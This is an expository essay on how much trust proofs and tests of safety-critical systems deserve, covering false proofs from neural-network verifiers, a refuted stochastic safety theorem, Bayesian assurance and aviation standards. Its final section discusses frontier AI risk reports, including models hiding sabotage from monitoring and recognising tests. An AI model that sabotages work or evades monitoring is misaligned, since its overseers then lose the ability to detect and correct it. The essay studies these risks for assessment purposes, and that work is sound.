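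In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built problems with known answers. They trained small networks to make a mistake at one chosen point and to resist attacks everywhere else nearby. They kept only the 206 mistakes that strong attacks failed to find, so any tool that reported a proof for one of these problems had to be wrong.

Three leading tools have reported false proofs. Marabou's 2023 version did so for 29 of the 30 problems on three of the networks. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, and NeuralSAT each did so for all ten problems on two other networks when they used one of their two search strategies. Both relied on the same software library, which wrongly assumed that the windows in a pooling layer never overlap, so agreement between them would have given an assessor very little evidence that the proofs were correct. The library's developers have since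 fixed the bug.

The competition now includes problems of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues note that every such problem in the 2025 edition had a counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues list a second type of network in the 2026 set.

A clean result on such a benchmark is itself statistical evidence. If a verifier made no false claims on 206 independent problems, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of about 1.4% on its rate of false claims, with 95% confidence. But a bug usually affects a whole type of network, so it is better to count the 25 networks with hidden mistakes, which raises the limit to about 11%. Even 11% is too low for a verifier that passed mainly by running out of time.

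### A false theorem about random disturbances

Mistakes can also enter before anyone writes software. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended barrier functions to systems with random disturbances. Its Theorem 3 concerns a function h that is at least 0 exactly where the system is safe. According to the theorem, if the controller always keeps the expected rate of change of h at or above −h, the system will stay safe forever with probability 1.

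*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem with a particle that moves at random along a line and has no drift. The particle is safe while its position is at least 0, and h is the position itself. The expected rate of change of h is 0, which is never below −h while the particle is safe, so the theorem applies and puts the probability of staying safe at 100%. But the particle is certain to go below 0 eventually, so the true probability is 0%.

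The proof divided time into the intervals between successive crossings of a chosen level, and showed by induction that safety holds in each interval. But a randomly moving particle that reaches a level crosses it infinitely often within an instant. The intervals have no length, so the induction never gets past the first crossing. The correction by So and colleagues lists five later works that used the guarantee. Andrew Clark, who wrote the original paper, co-wrote the correction.

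They also proved that a replacement is valid, but it requires more of the controller. If the noise stays constant near the boundary, the push away from the boundary has to grow without limit as the system approaches it, and it has to grow fast enough. A push proportional to 1/√h, for example, can still fail. No real motor can push with unlimited force, so an engineer with such a system would have to settle for a bound on the probability of failure over a fixed period.

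### Verifiers that show their work

A proof assistant such as Lean would have rejected the induction, because it accepts no step without a justification. Proof-producing verifiers apply the same idea to neural networks. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to also output a proof record that a much simpler program can check.

For the earlier two-neuron network, y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), such a record would list the two branches and, for each, the slope λ of the line that bounds the second neuron from below (0 when x is negative, ½ otherwise). The checker confirms that the branches cover every input, that each bound follows from the network's definition, and that the arithmetic is right. It can use exact fractions, which are too slow for the search but fast enough for checking. A rounding error or a bug in the search can then stop the verifier from finding a proof,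 but cannot make the checker accept a false one.

The checker has to derive the bounds from the network itself, because if it copied them from the verifier, it would miss the mistake about pooling windows. The record also covers only exact arithmetic unless someone has modelled the deployed network's rounding. Zhou and colleagues add that existing proof-producing methods work only with a particular verifier, so hidden counterexamples are still needed to test other verifiers.

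### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, that a proof cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do, even if every tool is correct and the proof describes the exact code the computer runs. Mathematicians can prove things with certainty about an algorithm, which is an abstract object. But a running program is a physical process, so a proof about it needs premises about how the machine behaves, and people can learn whether those premises are true only by observation.

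Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that the article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous", and complained that Fetzer had wrongly described their field as claiming absolute certainty. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly in 1989 that all applied mathematics proves things about models, which can be wrong. Engineers rely on such a model when they design a bridge, and nobody concludes that their calculations are useless.

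Some claims of formal proof, however, were exaggerated. Researchers at the British defence ministry had designed a microprocessor called VIPER and promoted it as formally proved. Charter Technologies, which had a licence to exploit it, sued the ministry in 1991, arguing that the proof covered less than the publicity suggested. Charter went out of business before a court could decide.

Fetzer's conclusion is correct, and Andrew Dickson's 2024 criticism of guaranteed safe AI has much the same basis. But the premises a proof needs are often easier to test than the program. One model of a processor can be used in every proof about code for that processor, and every program run on the processor provides some evidence about the model, whereas testing a single program mostly provides evidence about that program. Fetzer's argument implies that an assessor needs a probability for the premises as well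 as for the proof.

### Adding up the doubts

A system with a proved bound can fail in three ways. The chain of theorems and tools behind the proof may contain an error, the model or specification may be wrong, or everything may be right and the system may hit the small chance of failure that the proof allows. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, limits the total:

P(failure) ≤ P(proof chain flawed) + P(model or specification wrong) + proved bound.

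This holds whether or not the doubts are independent. Suppose an assessor puts them at 10^−2 and 10^−3, and the proved bound for a year of service is 10^−6. The total is 0.011001, or about 1.1%. Improving one term at a time has very different effects:

| Improvement | Limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1001% |
| Proved bound reduced from 10^−6 to 10^−9 | 1.1000001% |
| Doubt about the model reduced from 10^−3 to 10^−4 | 1.0101% |
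| Doubt about the proof chain reduced from 10^−2 to 10^−3 | 0.2001% |

If there is a 1% chance that the proof chain is flawed, lowering the proved bound a thousandfold changes almost nothing, so the developer should spend the money on an independent checker instead. Given what SoundnessBench found, 1% is not especially pessimistic for a tool with no separate checker.

The sum treats every flaw as a failure, which usually overstates the risk, because a system with a flawed proof may still work well. If tests in realistic conditions showed that the system would fail in at most 1 year in 1,000 even with a flawed proof or a wrong model, the first term would become 10^−2 × 10^−3 = 10^−5 and the second 10^−6. The total would be 1.2 × 10^−5, about 900 times lower. Statistics can repair the weakest part of a formal argument in this way, but the calculation needs a probability, and a test provides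 a confidence level instead.

### Why 95% confidence is not a 5% doubt

If 300 random runs produce no failures, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The chance that a system which passed has a higher failure rate also depends on how common such systems are, as with Rabin's test for prime numbers, so the remaining 5% cannot simply be added to the other doubts in the safety argument.

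Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 systems, of which 9,900 fail slightly more than 1% of the time and 100 never fail. About 485 of the bad systems pass, along with all 100 good ones, so 83% of the certificates are false. If 100 systems were bad and 9,900 were good, the same test, with the same 95% confidence, would pass about 5 bad systems and all the good ones, so 0.05% of the certificates would be false.

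The claim about the backlog that combined 12,434 observed steps with a proof therefore kept its two numbers separate. Before seeing any data, a developer may add β to the other error rates for a whole procedure, but the 10^−2 probability of a flawed proof is a judgement about one particular proof. Combining that judgement with test results requires Bayes' rule, and so some belief about the system held before the test.

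### The probability of perfection

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out in 2012 what a proof can contribute to such a calculation. They call a program perfect if it would never fail, however long anyone used it. A proof, along with other checks, gives an assessor a reason to assign some probability to the program being perfect.

This solves a problem with backup systems. Suppose an AI system drives dangerously on 1 trip in 1,000, and a simple backup is meant to take over when it does. If the backup fails in 1 emergency in 100, we cannot simply multiply the two figures, because the same icy road may cause both to fail. Suppose instead that 1 in 100 is the chance that the backup has any fault at all. Whether it has a fault does not depend on which trip the car is making, so a difficult trip cannot make a fault more likely. There is a 99% chance that the backup always works, and we can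 assume that otherwise it never does. The chance of an accident on a random trip is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000.

Multiplying the two figures assumes that both are known. In practice an assessor is unsure of them, and one mistake, such as a wrong specification, could invalidate both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the probability of such a shared mistake to the product. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, it is 100 times larger than the product of 1 in 100,000.

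### Combining a doubtful proof with a clean record

The hardest part of using Bayes' rule is stating beliefs in full. An assessor might be 90% confident that a system is perfect but have no idea how often it would fail if it isn't. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only the 90% figure and fills in the rest with the assumptions that make the conclusion worst. Zhao and colleagues used this method to reduce the test mileage for self-driving cars.

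Suppose the system has now run for a year without failing, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it fails in the second year. Let q be the chance that an imperfect system gets through a year. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a failure in the second year is

0.1·q(1 − q) / (0.9 + 0.1·q).

An imperfect system will probably survive the second year if q is close to 1, and would almost certainly have failed already if q is close to 0. The chance of failure in the second year is highest, at 2.6%, when q is about 0.49.

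The proof alone leaves a 10% chance of failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's argument, a clean year alone gives someone with no prior opinion only even odds of another. Together they support a claim of less than 3%. The result depends on how far ahead the assessor looks:

| Further service, compared with the clean record | Worst case if 90% sure of perfection | Worst case if 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
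| One tenth as long | 0.37% | 0.035% |
| Equally long | 2.6% | 0.25% |
| Ten times as long | 7.3% | 0.72% |

An operator can therefore start with a few machines and add more as the record grows. In the earlier sum, the doubts about the proof chain and the model came to 1.1% for a year of service. One clean year reduces that total to about 0.28%, whereas lowering the proved bound a thousandfold had hardly any effect.

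The method works only if the second year resembles the first and someone notices any failure. A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero and removes the benefit of the proof. The 90% must cover the model and the specification as well as the code. Nobody can measure it directly, but an assessor can base it on evidence such as the tools' error record or the number of faults reviewers found in similar proofs.

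### One in a billion in aviation

Aviation limits each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to one in 10^9 flight hours. According to European guidance, serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused around a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed 10^−7 per hour for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which left 10^−9 for each. The guidance also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, whatever its probability.

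Engineers calculate these probabilities for hardware from the failure rates of parts, but there is no accepted way to calculate them for software. Instead, the standard DO-178C prescribes how carefully to develop a program. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, including tests showing that each condition in a decision can affect its outcome. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with proofs.

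Meeting 71 objectives doesn't establish the 10^−9 figure. The approach works anyway, and Rushby's explanation is that the objectives provide evidence of perfection, which years of service then strengthen. This is plausible and matches the table above, but it depends on requirements that people can write down and on programs that change slowly.

Learned components fit this system badly, because no line of code in a neural network corresponds to a requirement. In 2024 the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published guidance for machine learning that assists pilots or works alongside them. The guidance covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service. Developers have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and monitor the network in use. So aviation has accepted some statistical evidence for learned components,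 but only where a person or a conventional system can still catch their errors.

### What frontier developers offer

Developers of the most capable AI models publish a different kind of safety argument. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 assesses the danger that a model with access to an organisation's systems will misuse that access, and supports its assessment with eight claims. These include that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An earlier Anthropic report rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". The August report breaks the expected harm into parts, much as the sum of doubts does, but grades them in words. It contains neither a proof that a model is safe nor a sampled bound on the probability of catastrophe.

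The parts also share the premise that models are bad at hiding sabotage. Several claims treat the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if that premise holds. Anthropic makes the premise its first claim and lists the possibility that it is wrong among the report's limitations. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model would sabotage its developer's work. If monitoring would catch such a model 90% of the time, a clean record reduces the suspicion to 1.1%. If it would catch the model only 10% of the time, the suspicion is still 9.1%. The sum of doubts should therefore include a separate term for the chance that the premise is wrong, which may well be the largest term.

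METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

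Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their review, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders cannot check that judgement, so this evidence is much less transferable than a proof or a published set of test results.

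Assessors outside the company can disagree with its gradings but have little basis for calculating their own. METR (2026) had already objected in May that an earlier report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for the risks of automated research. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control.

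Expert judgement is still evidence, and it may be the best available for a general-purpose model, because nobody can write the specification that a proof would need and a model that recognises tests can make a sampled bound misleading. But an argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe becomes less convincing as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.
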